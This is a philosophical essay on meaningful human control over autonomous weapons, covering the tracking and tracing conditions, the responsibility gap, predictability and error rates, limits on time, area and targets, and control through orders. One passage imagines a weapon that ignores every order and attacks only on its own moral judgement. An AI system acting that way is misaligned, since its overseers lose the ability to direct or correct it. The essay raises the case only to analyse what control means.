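Tracking requires a system both to detect the relevant facts and to follow the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A munition that detected children without error and attacked them anyway would meet only the first requirement. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who might be a legitimate target. The people in charge would then have reason to change the plan, and a system that tracks their reasons would change its behaviour too.

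A weapon can fail to respond to the relevant facts, for example if it has a rule against attacking children but can't recognise a child. It can also fail to respond to human reasons, for example if it recognises children but has no rule against attacking them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the system respond to both "demonstrably and verifiably", however many layers of software and hardware lie between the person and the effect. A weapon that doesn't would be like someone acting under a powerful drug. The behaviour originates in a human mind, but that mind doesn't rationally control it.

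They thought in 2018 that existing robotic weapons failed on both counts. The weapons couldn't follow the reasoning about necessity and proportionality that the law requires, or tell civilians who had apparently taken up arms from other civilians. If such weapons started attacks without supervision in a disorderly environment, no one would have meaningful control over them. They agree with Asaro and Sharkey about those weapons but not about the principle, because on their account a better weapon in a more suitable place might be under meaningful control even if no one approved or watched its attacks. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, similarly argues that it can be permissible to use weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time.

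### Tracing

The *tracing* condition is the machine version of ownership. Philosophers of responsibility speak of tracing when someone is responsible now because of something she did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident when it happens, but she was sober when she chose to drink, knowing she would drive, and her responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

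Autonomous systems involve more people, and responsibility can trace back through many of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision-avoidance systems that can make an airliner swerve in an emergency. Pilots normally defer to the system when they have only a split second to act, though they can override it. If the system prevents a pilot from doing what he ought to do, he may be responsible if he could have checked it beforehand and didn't. But no pilot can check everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in their duties, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that users can check.

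Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive their condition from such cases. At least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also, at the same time, understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold the system's behaviour against them.

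The two requirements belong together because tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. A person who knows that a munition confuses tractors with armoured vehicles can do something about it, but may leave the problem to others unless they also expect to answer for the deaths of farmers. That expectation gives them a motive to act, which is of little use if they don't know what the problem is.

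How much this person has to understand is an open question (see the next section). Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves, or whether one needs an expert's knowledge of its inner logic. He thinks the framework leaves this vague on purpose, so that people can adapt it to different machines. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, people asked whether the safety driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators were responsible. In Kozlovski's view, simply naming the driver or an engineer as the responsible person wouldn't satisfy the tracing condition. Whoever has that role also needs training for it, and the system has to make it technically possible for them to act on their responsibility.

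### A guilty commander and an overconfident one

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test their account on two military cases. In the first, a commander knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. They say she has meaningful human control. The tracing condition holds because she understands the weapon and is plainly culpable for what it does. The tracking condition also holds because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and to the features of the environment that matter to her plan.

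They regard meaningful human control as necessary for acceptable conduct, but not sufficient. People with excellent control over their weapons can do terrible things with them, so a war crime can be an exercise of meaningful human control, though it may seem perverse to call it one.

More strangely, the verdict makes control depend on what the commander wants. Suppose a second commander launches the same weapon at the same place, and it kills the same people, but she wanted it to spare civilians. The weapon can't do that, so it fails to track her reasons. The attack was therefore under meaningful human control only when the ruthless commander launched it. I think this is less absurd than it sounds. An arsonist with a can of petrol can burn down a whole terrace but can't burn only the middle house, and it seems right to say that he has more control over the result if he wants the whole terrace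 to burn. (Shepherd's measure similarly gave a high score to anyone with a sufficiently undemanding intention.) But it does mean that a weapon certified as controllable for one user may not be controllable for the next.

In their second case, nobody means any harm. The programmers know exactly what the weapon can't do, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience.

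| | Understands the weapon's limits | Accepts responsibility for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commanders | No | Yes |

Together, these people have the knowledge and sense of responsibility that tracing requires, but no individual has both, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap, a possibility that a later section examines. An official procedure that makes commanders responsible would not fix this, because the commanders already accept responsibility but need to understand the weapon better.

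One could dispute the diagnosis by pointing to the words "in the position to understand". A commander who skipped a thorough army course on the weapon was arguably in a position to understand its limits, unlike one who was never offered such a course, so the tracing condition would be met in her case. The condition seems to work well for assigning blame, since a commander who could have found out but didn't has no excuse. It protects people less well, because the munition does the same damage whether or not its commander could have understood it.

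Tracing requires only one suitable person, which causes a similar problem. Suppose one programmer comes to accept that people may blame him for the weapon's behaviour. The tracing condition, as worded, is now met, but the commanders who choose where to send the weapon still overrate it. To prevent accidents, an army would need the person who decides on the attack to meet both requirements, or at least to listen to someone who does.

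### Near and distant reasons

A person usually has many reasons for doing one thing, so saying that a system must follow "the relevant reasons" doesn't settle which ones it must follow. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to order these reasons on a scale from *proximal*, or near, to *distal*, or distant. Near reasons are usually closer in time to the behaviour and simpler, while distant ones are broader plans, values and norms. In an example of theirs that Veluwenkamp quotes, an automated car steers right. The driver wants it to do so because she intends to leave the motorway to go home, where she wants an early night so that she can do well at work.

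A machine can respond to near reasons and still fail on distant ones. A car that brakes, merges and gives way whenever the driver intends it to may not serve her plan to get home safely. Distant reasons also include those of other people. According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), a driver contributes near reasons to the control of a car, and society contributes distant values and norms.

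For weapons, this implies that more automation can mean better human control, which supporters of direct control would find odd. A remotely piloted drone that obeys every movement of the joystick follows its crew's near reasons perfectly. One that refuses to fire when it detects the markings of an ambulance sometimes overrides those reasons, but if the crew has fired in haste, it follows their more distant wish not to kill patients, as well as the army's rules. Measured by distant reasons, the second, more automated drone is under better human control. A designer could generalise this by letting the more distant reason take priority whenever two conflict. But distant reasons are vague, and that policy could stop a commander from firing back at an ambulance full of enemy gunmen.

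Distant reasons are also hard to convey to an AI agent. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as an assistant that answers dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. If she approved each reply, she would lose the benefit of the assistant, and if she only reviewed the general pattern later, she would notice some harms too late. The paper compares this with delegating to a human subordinate, who has absorbed the employer's values through training and working life. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Nobody can rely on this with an AI agent, so its user has to set out her distant reasons explicitly beforehand, as a structured set of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and refer a matter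 to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the set.

Baum and colleagues are not writing about weapons, and the last step applies poorly to munitions. A researcher can apologise for a rude email and change the instructions, but a munition's first mistake may kill someone. Their contrast with human subordinates does apply, however. A platoon ordered to destroy six ammunition trucks will probably hold fire if it finds wounded prisoners in one of them, even if nobody mentioned prisoners in the orders. A munition will hold fire only if somebody thought of that possibility, or of a broader rule that covers it, and gave the munition a way to detect it.

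### An ambiguity in "reasons"

Veluwenkamp found a further problem in the word "reasons". A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating* reason is what leads a person to act, which Veluwenkamp, following Davidson, takes to be a combination of belief and desire. In his example, Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. People can also know the facts but be wrong about what those facts count in favour of.

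Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, like others who have tried to apply the account, write of systems tracking people's intentions, plans and goals. These are mental states, so they are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Someone under hypnosis acts on motivating reasons, as does an addict who takes a drug because she craves it and believes it will satisfy her, but both lack control because they can't respond to the *good* reasons they have for acting otherwise. He concludes that if meaningful human control gets its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a system has to track normative reasons. The scale from near to distant reasons still applies, since there are normative reasons at every distance.

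The difference between motivating and normative reasons could decide what a weapon does. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a building that she believes is a barracks but is in fact a school. A weapon that follows her motivating reasons would attack it, while one that follows normative reasons and can recognise a school would not. This commander would be grateful for the second weapon, because it does what she would have wanted if she had known the facts.

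The ruthless commander has no good reason for her unlawful attack, so a weapon that carries it out seems to follow only her motivating reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it is then hard to see how tracking could hold. Yet she is the clearest example of a responsible person in the discussion. A defender of Veluwenkamp could say that the mechanism includes the commander as well as the weapon. She can recognise good reasons not to launch and would have acted on some such reasons, even though she ignored the ones she had. The arrangement as a whole was therefore responsive to normative reasons up to the launch, in Fischer and Ravizza's broad sense. This defence preserves the verdict that she is responsible, but only by considering her deliberation and ignoring how the weapon behaves once it is in the air.

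Veluwenkamp's own worry is that tracking may not tell us who is responsible. Some reasons are *agent-relative*. For example, I have a reason to visit my mother that strangers don't have. Other reasons are *agent-neutral*, which means that everyone has them. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone ought to promote happiness, no matter whose it is. If they are right, a designer, an operator and a general all have the same moral reasons concerning a given attack. The weapon then follows either everyone's reasons or no one's, so we can't find out who is responsible by asking whose reasons it follows.

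He sees three ways to avoid the problem. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but that would rule out a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they would need support from something other than Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could use only tracing, not tracking, to assign responsibility. He prefers the last option, and it does make the account tidier, because tracking would then concern only whether the weapon does what there is good reason to do, leaving tracing to determine who answers for it.

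Kozlovski adds that even a complete list of reasons may not favour a single course of action once the reasons are weighed against one another. He calls this *reasons underdetermination*. For example, attacking a mortar crew now might endanger two bystanders, while waiting ten minutes might endanger a friendly patrol. If neither side's reasons outweigh the other's, both attacking and waiting are consistent with tracking. A person or the software still has to pick one, and if the software does, no human reason explains why it picked that option over the other. Kozlovski thinks such cases are a problem for tracing as well as tracking.

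### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires a system to follow human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They acknowledge that a weapon may ignore its operator's reasons in some circumstances and still meet the condition, if it sufficiently follows those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. Deciding whose reasons are relevant means deciding which norms the system should serve, and two people who both accept the tracking condition may disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

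This seriously limits the account for anyone who hoped it would settle disputes. Kuilman applies the point to designers, who can hardly know every relevant detail, value and person in advance, and recommends ways for people to contest a system's design throughout its life. With weapons, the people who most need to contest the design are often in the target area, and no army will consult them. Normative reasons would help, because a civilian's safety is a reason for everyone not to attack her, whether or not she has a say. If tracking covers only the intentions of those who build and use the weapon, her safety counts only as far as they care about it or the law requires them to.

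The difficulty is sharper if an enemy officer breaks into a munition's software and turns it against the army that launched it. Suppose he understands the weapon, knows that people will blame him, and the weapon now follows his reasons exactly. The munition then meets both conditions for meaningful human control, even though the army has lost control of it. The sensible repair is to ask whether a weapon is under a particular person's control, rather than under human control in general. Veluwenkamp's definition already does this. It says that a system is under the meaningful human control of an agent, in a context, if that agent has the kind of control that makes them responsible for it. By this definition, the munition is under the enemy officer's control and no longer under the commander's. The idea of tracking does not determine which of them should control it.

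### Control or alignment

In AI research, the *alignment problem* is the task of getting a machine to act on the right goals or values. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of this problem, since the system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. His description suggests a criticism he doesn't intend, that a machine might do everything good reasons require without anybody controlling it.

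Suppose a weapon has excellent moral judgement. It attacks only when an attack is justified, and it ignores every order. If the commander orders a justified attack, the weapon carries it out because it is justified, not because she ordered it. This weapon tracks normative reasons about as well as anything could. But on Dennett's definition the commander doesn't control it, because she can't bring about whichever result she wants. She is like the tenant with the locked thermostat on a day when the landlord happens to have chosen a comfortable temperature.

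Tracking motivating reasons avoids this result. If the weapon would have attacked a different target had the commander wanted it to, she has roughly the power that Dennett describes. So there seems to be a trade-off. Tracking motivating reasons is recognisably a kind of control, but hasty and wicked commanders can have it too. Tracking normative reasons gives more protection to the people in the target area, but it looks less like control by anyone.

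Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could correctly reply that guidance control never required power over alternatives. But the learner guided the dual-control car because the process that turned the wheel was her own. The excellent weapon's judgement isn't the commander's in any obvious sense, so someone has to own it in the way that tracing describes.

It is doubtful that tracing is enough to show that someone has control. An engineer might understand a weapon thoroughly, argue against its use, lose the argument and expect to be blamed when it goes wrong. She would have the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires, but no influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could exclude her by saying that blaming her wouldn't be legitimate. But if it wouldn't be legitimate because she had no control, they are explaining control in terms of legitimate blame and legitimate blame in terms of control.

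They can avoid the circularity because they also say that legitimate blame depends on a person's position in a system of legal and social duties. The commander had the duty to decide and the engineer didn't. Kuilman similarly argues that tracing tends to rely on causal facts and on what people know, and that these give a poor account of responsibility without normative conditions as well. He asks, for instance, whether a designer should answer for a user's actions when the technology invited them but did not force them. Kozlovski's requirement that the responsible person be able to act on their responsibility would exclude the powerless engineer more directly, but it would also bring back a need for some of the practical power over the weapon that the account had seemed to do without.

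### Measuring tracking and tracing

If control must be demonstrable and verifiable, somebody has to be able to test for it. Calvert thinks the philosophical concept of meaningful human control isn't yet explicit enough to guide practice. He reports that work on automated driving has made some progress, while work in defence has stalled.

Tracking is hard to test because it concerns what a weapon *would* do. Suppose an army places ambulances in front of a munition's sensor in 300 independent trials, and it never selects one for attack. A munition that erred in 1% of cases would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with an error rate of about 1% at the usual 95% level of confidence. That figure applies only to ambulances and conditions like those in the trials, so if all 300 ambulances were clean, the army has learned little about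 muddy ones. The testers also have to decide beforehand that ambulances are among the things the weapon should respond to, so no test can settle whose reasons are relevant.

For tracing, Calvert describes a model that he and his colleagues developed for automated cars. It breaks the driving system into parts, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. A manufacturer could use such a score to compare two designs. But a single total could hide the failure in the case of the programmers and commanders. If one group scores highly for knowledge and the other for responsibility, the average will look acceptable even though no individual has both. Each person therefore has to be scored separately.

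Asking people whether they feel in control is easier but less reliable. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines how measurements of drivers' behaviour relate to their questionnaire answers about control in an experiment on partially automated driving. Evaluating control over weapons also requires both kinds of evidence, because the overconfident commander would rate her own control highly on any questionnaire. A better test would be to have her predict what the munition will do in twenty trials and then run them. If she keeps predicting that it will spare the muddy ambulance and it keeps attacking, she doesn't understand the weapon, however confident she feels. Her sense of responsibility is harder to test, because she can sign a form accepting responsibility and face no consequences until something goes wrong.

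## What a controller must know and be able to predict

More training may help a commander who can't predict what her munition will do in twenty trials. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that training can't solve this problem for machines that learn, because even their builders can't predict what the machines will do. If he is right, nobody has much control over such a machine.

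### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the idea that an operating manual transfers control of a device from the manufacturer to the user. The manual describes what the device will do in normal use, so the user can handle it predictably and according to her own decisions. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, in that everyone knows it may set fire to the curtains and nobody expects it to explode. The user of a candle that does explode therefore has less control over it.

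Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using records it made on Mars. In another of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but couldn't have predicted that wait.

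Matthias gives technical reasons for this. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so people can only test it on examples. A system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error in the environment where it operates, and it has to make mistakes there to improve. Because it keeps changing, earlier tests go out of date. The programmer, who once knew every line of the code, becomes a "creator of 'software organisms'" whose workings she can't check. His examples of machines that act out of their creators' sight include the targeting systems of military missiles.

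The argument has four steps:

1. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it picks up while working, as well as on its original program.
2. So neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do.
3. People control a machine only as far as they can predict what it will do.
4. So nobody controls it, or not enough to answer for what it does.

The first two steps are true of only some machines. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) concludes that people lack control over and knowledge of autonomous systems only in some cases. An army can also stop a weapon from learning once training is over, so that the first step doesn't apply to it. The second may still apply, because a network is no easier to interpret once it has stopped changing.

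The argument depends mostly on its third step, which isn't true in general. A rider can't predict when a nervous horse will shy, but she controls it with the reins when it does. Prediction isn't enough for control either, since astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but can't change them.

But a commander who launches a munition with no radio link can't correct it the way the rider corrects her horse, so her control depends on what she expects it to do. The third step is nearly true in her case. Matthias's argument works only if "what it will do" means the same thing in the second step as in the third.

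### Each act, the range of acts and the error rate

Suppose a munition is about to patrol a road. Someone might predict *each act*, for example that it will strike the third lorry in a convoy at 10.42. They might predict the *range of acts*, for example that it will strike only vehicles above a certain size, inside one valley, within the next ten minutes. Or they might predict the *rate of error*, for example that it will attack about two in every hundred civilian vehicles it meets.

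A casino can make the last two predictions about its roulette wheel but not the first. It doesn't know where the ball will land on any given spin, only that it will land in one of 37 pockets and that over many spins the house will keep about 1/37 (2.7%) of the money staked. It therefore has a good deal of control over its income but none over which customers lose.

Matthias's examples of the lift and the Mars vehicle show that people can't predict each of the machine's acts. This alone doesn't mean they lack control, because control doesn't usually require predicting each act. A gunner, for example, can't predict exactly where each shell will fall. Matthias rejects an appeal to rates in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But even if responsibility requires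 a guarantee, control doesn't. No marksman can guarantee a hit, and Shepherd's measure of control is itself a rate.

The law of war requires armies to direct attacks at a "specific military objective", but lawyers disagree about how specific the objective must be when the weapon is autonomous. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), some think a class of targets can be specific enough, while others think it must be one particular target. A user can satisfy the first reading by predicting the range of the weapon's acts, but the second requires something close to predicting each act.

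In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks users to make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Users don't have to predict each act, but they do have to predict the range of possible acts, which is demanding. The ICRC is much less willing to rely on predicted rates. Where people can describe the performance of a swarm or a learning weapon only by probabilities, it finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects.

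A commander needs to know both the range of outcomes a weapon might produce and the rate at which they occur. Almost any weapon might hit a bystander, so she needs to know whether this will happen once in ten attacks or once in ten thousand. She also needs to know what else it might hit, because a weapon that errs once in a thousand strikes might err by hitting an empty lorry or a full hospital. She needs to predict the particular act only if she wants one particular target destroyed, like the commander who had to choose among six trucks.

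### How much the user has to understand

Predicting the range takes some understanding of the weapon, which again raises Kozlovski's question of whether the responsible person needs to know only how a system typically behaves or also its inner logic. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes a *predictable* system, which does what people expect, from an *understandable* one, which does it for reasons they can grasp.

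The network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them could be predictable without being understandable, but someone who knew only its success rate would not know that it would fail without snow in the background.

The ICRC asks users to understand a weapon's sensors and target profile, and how darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures might affect them. It compares this with guided bombs, whose users have to know whether the guidance relies on GPS or a laser, because an enemy can defeat laser guidance with smoke. Users need to know what the weapon responds to and what would mislead it. This requires more than a record of the weapon's typical behaviour, but much less than an engineer's knowledge.

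The manufacturer of a simple sensor can put this information in the manual, but perhaps nobody has it for a neural network, because tests show only how the network handled the examples someone thought to try. This part of Matthias's argument holds even if control doesn't require predicting each act.

### Miller's reply

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) accepts that weapons which adjust themselves in response to their surroundings are less predictable than others, and that this can reduce human control. But control comes in degrees, so people can still have some control over a less predictable weapon. He thinks opponents of these weapons should instead argue that people have some control over them, but too little to be morally acceptable. He doubts that this is always true. For example, a weapon might not learn during a mission, and might have good sensor data, a small warhead and a range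 of a few kilometres, and its users might send it over trenches that civilians left long ago. He adds, more tentatively, that the stakes also matter, as when a country like Ukraine is fighting for its existence.

Miller's point about degrees seems right, but the circumstances he lists don't all affect control in the same way. Better sensor data lowers the error rate. A short range limits whom the weapon can reach, and a small warhead limits the harm from each mistake without making mistakes rarer. The stakes don't affect how much control a country has, although a country close to defeat may be justified in using a weapon it barely controls.

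Stopping the weapon from learning during a mission ensures that the army deploys the same weapon it tested, but the battlefield may still differ from the test range. A munition that can't learn may also repeat the same mistake throughout a mission. Matthias argues that machines in changing surroundings have to learn as they work. His example is a lift that should notice when a week-long conference has filled the 34th floor.

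Miller still rejects human-out-of-the-loop weapons, which nobody can stop, mainly because only people can understand moral principles and act on them. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one. But most of the circumstances he lists, such as empty trenches and a short range, take effect before launch. They make a munition's effects easier to foresee whether or not it has a radio link, so if a munition without one is unacceptable in those circumstances, unpredictability isn't the reason.

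### The same weapon in different places

An example with invented numbers shows why the absence of civilians matters. In it, a weapon recognises and attacks 95% of the military vehicles it encounters and wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian ones. It examines each vehicle once and has plenty of ammunition. The area contains 10 military vehicles, and only the number of civilian vehicles varies.

| Civilian vehicles | Expected correct strikes | Expected wrongful strikes | Wrongful share |
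|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |

With M military and C civilian vehicles, the wrongful share is

0.02C ÷ (0.02C + 0.95M).

The weapon is the same in every row. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% safe for civilian vehicles, yet most of its strikes in the last row would be wrongful because it encounters so many of those vehicles.

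A commander who knows both error rates but not the traffic can't tell which row applies. If she expects 100 civilian vehicles but there are 1,000 because it is market day, there will be ten times as many wrongful strikes as she planned for. Matthias worried about people's ignorance of the machine, but this commander knows the machine well and lacks information about the town.

Even a commander who has counted the traffic correctly controls only the average number of civilian vehicles the weapon will hit. She can foresee the actual number only roughly, and she cannot foresee which vehicles will be hit. With 100 civilian vehicles and an independent 2% chance of error for each, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

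By the ICRC's standard, she should not proceed. The ICRC regards an attack on military vehicles as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes too. This clearly covers the cases in the second and third rows, and probably the first, where the chance of at least one wrongful strike is still about 40%. With a single civilian vehicle the chance is 2%, and it is less clear whether a reasonable person would expect something that unlikely.

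The 2% rate also doesn't show which vehicles the weapon attacks by mistake. Suppose it attacks every van of one particular model and no other civilian vehicle, and this model made up 2% of the civilian vehicles in the tests. In a town where a parcel company owns 200 of these vans, the weapon would attack all 200. The 2% rate was accurate for the test range but doesn't apply to the town, and the commander could know this only if someone had found out what the mistakes had in common. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing what besides its intended targets could trigger a strike is also an indiscriminate attack.

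### Limits on time, area and targets

People can restrict what a weapon is able to do without explaining how it works, just as a farmer who can't predict where a bull will graze can keep it off the road with a fence. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written with the ICRC, proposes measures that "reduce or compensate for" unpredictability, including limits on the types of target and on the environment of use. These limits may not make the weapon's software any easier to understand, but they prevent some of the mistakes it could otherwise make.

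A limit on *duration* can greatly reduce the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose the 10 military vehicles in the example are parked in a depot beside a road, and 100 different civilian vehicles drive past every hour. The commander can expect the results in the second row of the table if the weapon is active for one hour, and those in the third row if it is active for ten. The extra nine hours add about 18 wrongful strikes and no correct ones.

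A limit on *area* reduces the wrongful share of strikes only if it excludes proportionally more civilian vehicles than military ones. If both are spread evenly across the area, halving it halves both kinds of strike, so fewer civilians die but 17% of the strikes are still wrongful. Drawing the boundary tightly around the depot and leaving out the road would do much more to reduce that share.

Limiting the *type of target* can lower the 2% itself. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, which are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A weapon that targets a submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The status of a tank is also more stable than that of a civilian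 object used by soldiers. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which supports the predictability requirement in the current United Nations draft, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers before the strike.

Armed forces already rely heavily on such limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects like missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Mines are the notorious exception. The empty stretch of sea that made the ten-minute munition seem controllable is therefore fairly typical of where these weapons are used.

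These limits work best when they don't depend on the software whose behaviour is in doubt. A munition with ten minutes of fuel will come down after about ten minutes even if its target recognition is very poor. A munition meant to stay inside an area on a digital map will do so only while its position data is accurate, and an enemy can make it leave that area by sending it false GPS signals.

### Deceived sensors and changed surroundings

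An error rate describes what happens when nobody is trying to cause errors. If the enemy learns which feature the weapon uses to identify targets, they can hide it on their own vehicles and add it to others. Suppose they fit 20 of the 100 civilian vehicles in the commander's area with something that makes the weapon attack half of them. She should then expect about 11.6 wrongful strikes instead of 2. Her limits on time and area don't prevent the extra strikes, because the altered vehicles are within the permitted area. Against such an enemy, she needs to know the worst the weapon could do, and the average from the test range is little help. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other deceptions among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peace.

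Recognition can also fail without deception, when the surroundings differ from those in which engineers trained or tested the system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This scenario is illustrative, so an army can't use it to estimate how much accuracy it would lose. UNIDIR warns that biased, poor-quality or unavailable data may make military AI unpredictable. In at least one deadly case, a much older system, the Patriot, misidentified a British Tornado because the aircraft fit its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile.

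Even a moderate loss of accuracy would matter. If the invented weapon recognised only 70% of military vehicles in the desert and wrongly attacked 6% of civilian ones, the commander with 100 civilian vehicles in the area could expect 7 correct strikes and 6 wrongful ones. The share of strikes that were wrongful would rise from 17% to 46%, and she could not have predicted this from her original test results. Strict limits on time or area have an advantage over promises of accuracy because they would still reduce the number of mistakes.

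The surroundings may also change after launch. The ICRC expects users to allow for changes they could reasonably foresee, such as a market opening at eight. Other changes are harder to foresee, and the attack itself may cause some of them. After the first explosion at the depot, families nearby may flee by car along the road that the commander had counted as nearly empty.

A controller who can predict what a weapon will hit may still fail to predict the attack's other effects. In one of Porter's imagined cases, an autonomous missile finds and destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory without killing anyone on the ground, but debris blocks and contaminates a village's only source of clean water. This has little to do with autonomy, since a missile aimed by hand would have scattered the same debris.

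With a working radio link, a supervisor who saw the fleeing families could call off the weapon. The link would help less with the disguised lorries, which would look like military vehicles on a screen that showed only the weapon's classifications.

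## Control through orders, planning and divided tasks

A commander who needs to know how busy a road will be usually relies on analysts to study it. Engineers test the weapon, lawyers check the plan, and other people carry out her order. Armies depend on this kind of control over what others do, and some philosophers and military lawyers think it extends to autonomous weapons.

### Control by giving an order

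Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines a commander who orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone finds a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, misidentifies them as a legitimate target and bombs them. Matthias would say that nobody had enough control over the drone to be responsible for the attack. Himmelreich replies that the commander did control something, and tries to specify what it was.

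He calls his notion *robust tracking control*. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

- If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If she did not give the order, the outcome would occur in none of them.

An "order" can be any instruction, including a mission description that a machine can process. Himmelreich claims only that these conditions are sufficient for control, not that they are necessary. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, he borrows the idea of tracking from Nozick. He wants the outcome to vary with whether someone gave the order, whereas they want the weapon's behaviour to vary with moral reasons. He models his notion on regulative control, so it includes power over alternatives, and making an outcome more likely is not enough for control. An officer who sends a munition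 after a truck that another unit is about to destroy anyway does not control whether the truck survives.

In Himmelreich's simplest case, a commander orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. The compound would not have been bombed without the order, so the commander controls whether it is bombed, even though the weapon does the bombing.

Himmelreich's next case is closer to the drone case. A commander orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission, and it bombs one. The commander doesn't control whether it bombs that particular target, since in similar situations the same order would have led it to another target or to none. But Himmelreich thinks the commander controls a broader, probabilistic outcome, in which the weapon is deployed and bombs either some target or nothing,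 because that outcome wouldn't have occurred without the order. A commander can therefore control a risk of harm without controlling a particular harm.

Two comparisons support this. In one, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. He can't choose which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In the other, the leader of a mountain rescue team knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. This is the opposite of what the leader wanted, but the leader chose to take the risk and can be asked to justify it. Himmelreich thinks the same is true of the drone's commander.

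### How much control this is

Himmelreich's broad outcome includes everything that might happen once the weapon is in the air, so controlling that outcome amounts to controlling whether to launch. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar but shorter argument that a commander who could choose whether to activate a weapon meets the control condition for responsibility, and could also foresee that the weapon might make mistakes.

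By this reasoning, someone who leaves the garden gate open controls the risk that the dog will reach the road. They do, and that may be a good reason to demand an explanation from them, but they still can't make the dog go to the park. The drone's commander also has less control than the killer with the machine. The killer can ensure that someone dies, because the machine will select one of the captives. The commander who sends out a patrol can't ensure even that, because the weapon may find nothing to attack.

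None of this refutes Himmelreich's account, which requires only enough control for the commander to be answerable. It matters more to people who want control in order to prevent wrongful deaths. They could extend his account by identifying the narrowest outcome a commander controls. The commander of the ten-minute munition at sea controls whether there is an attack that can hit only enemy warships, while the commander who chose the town controls only whether there is an attack that might hit hundreds of different vehicles.

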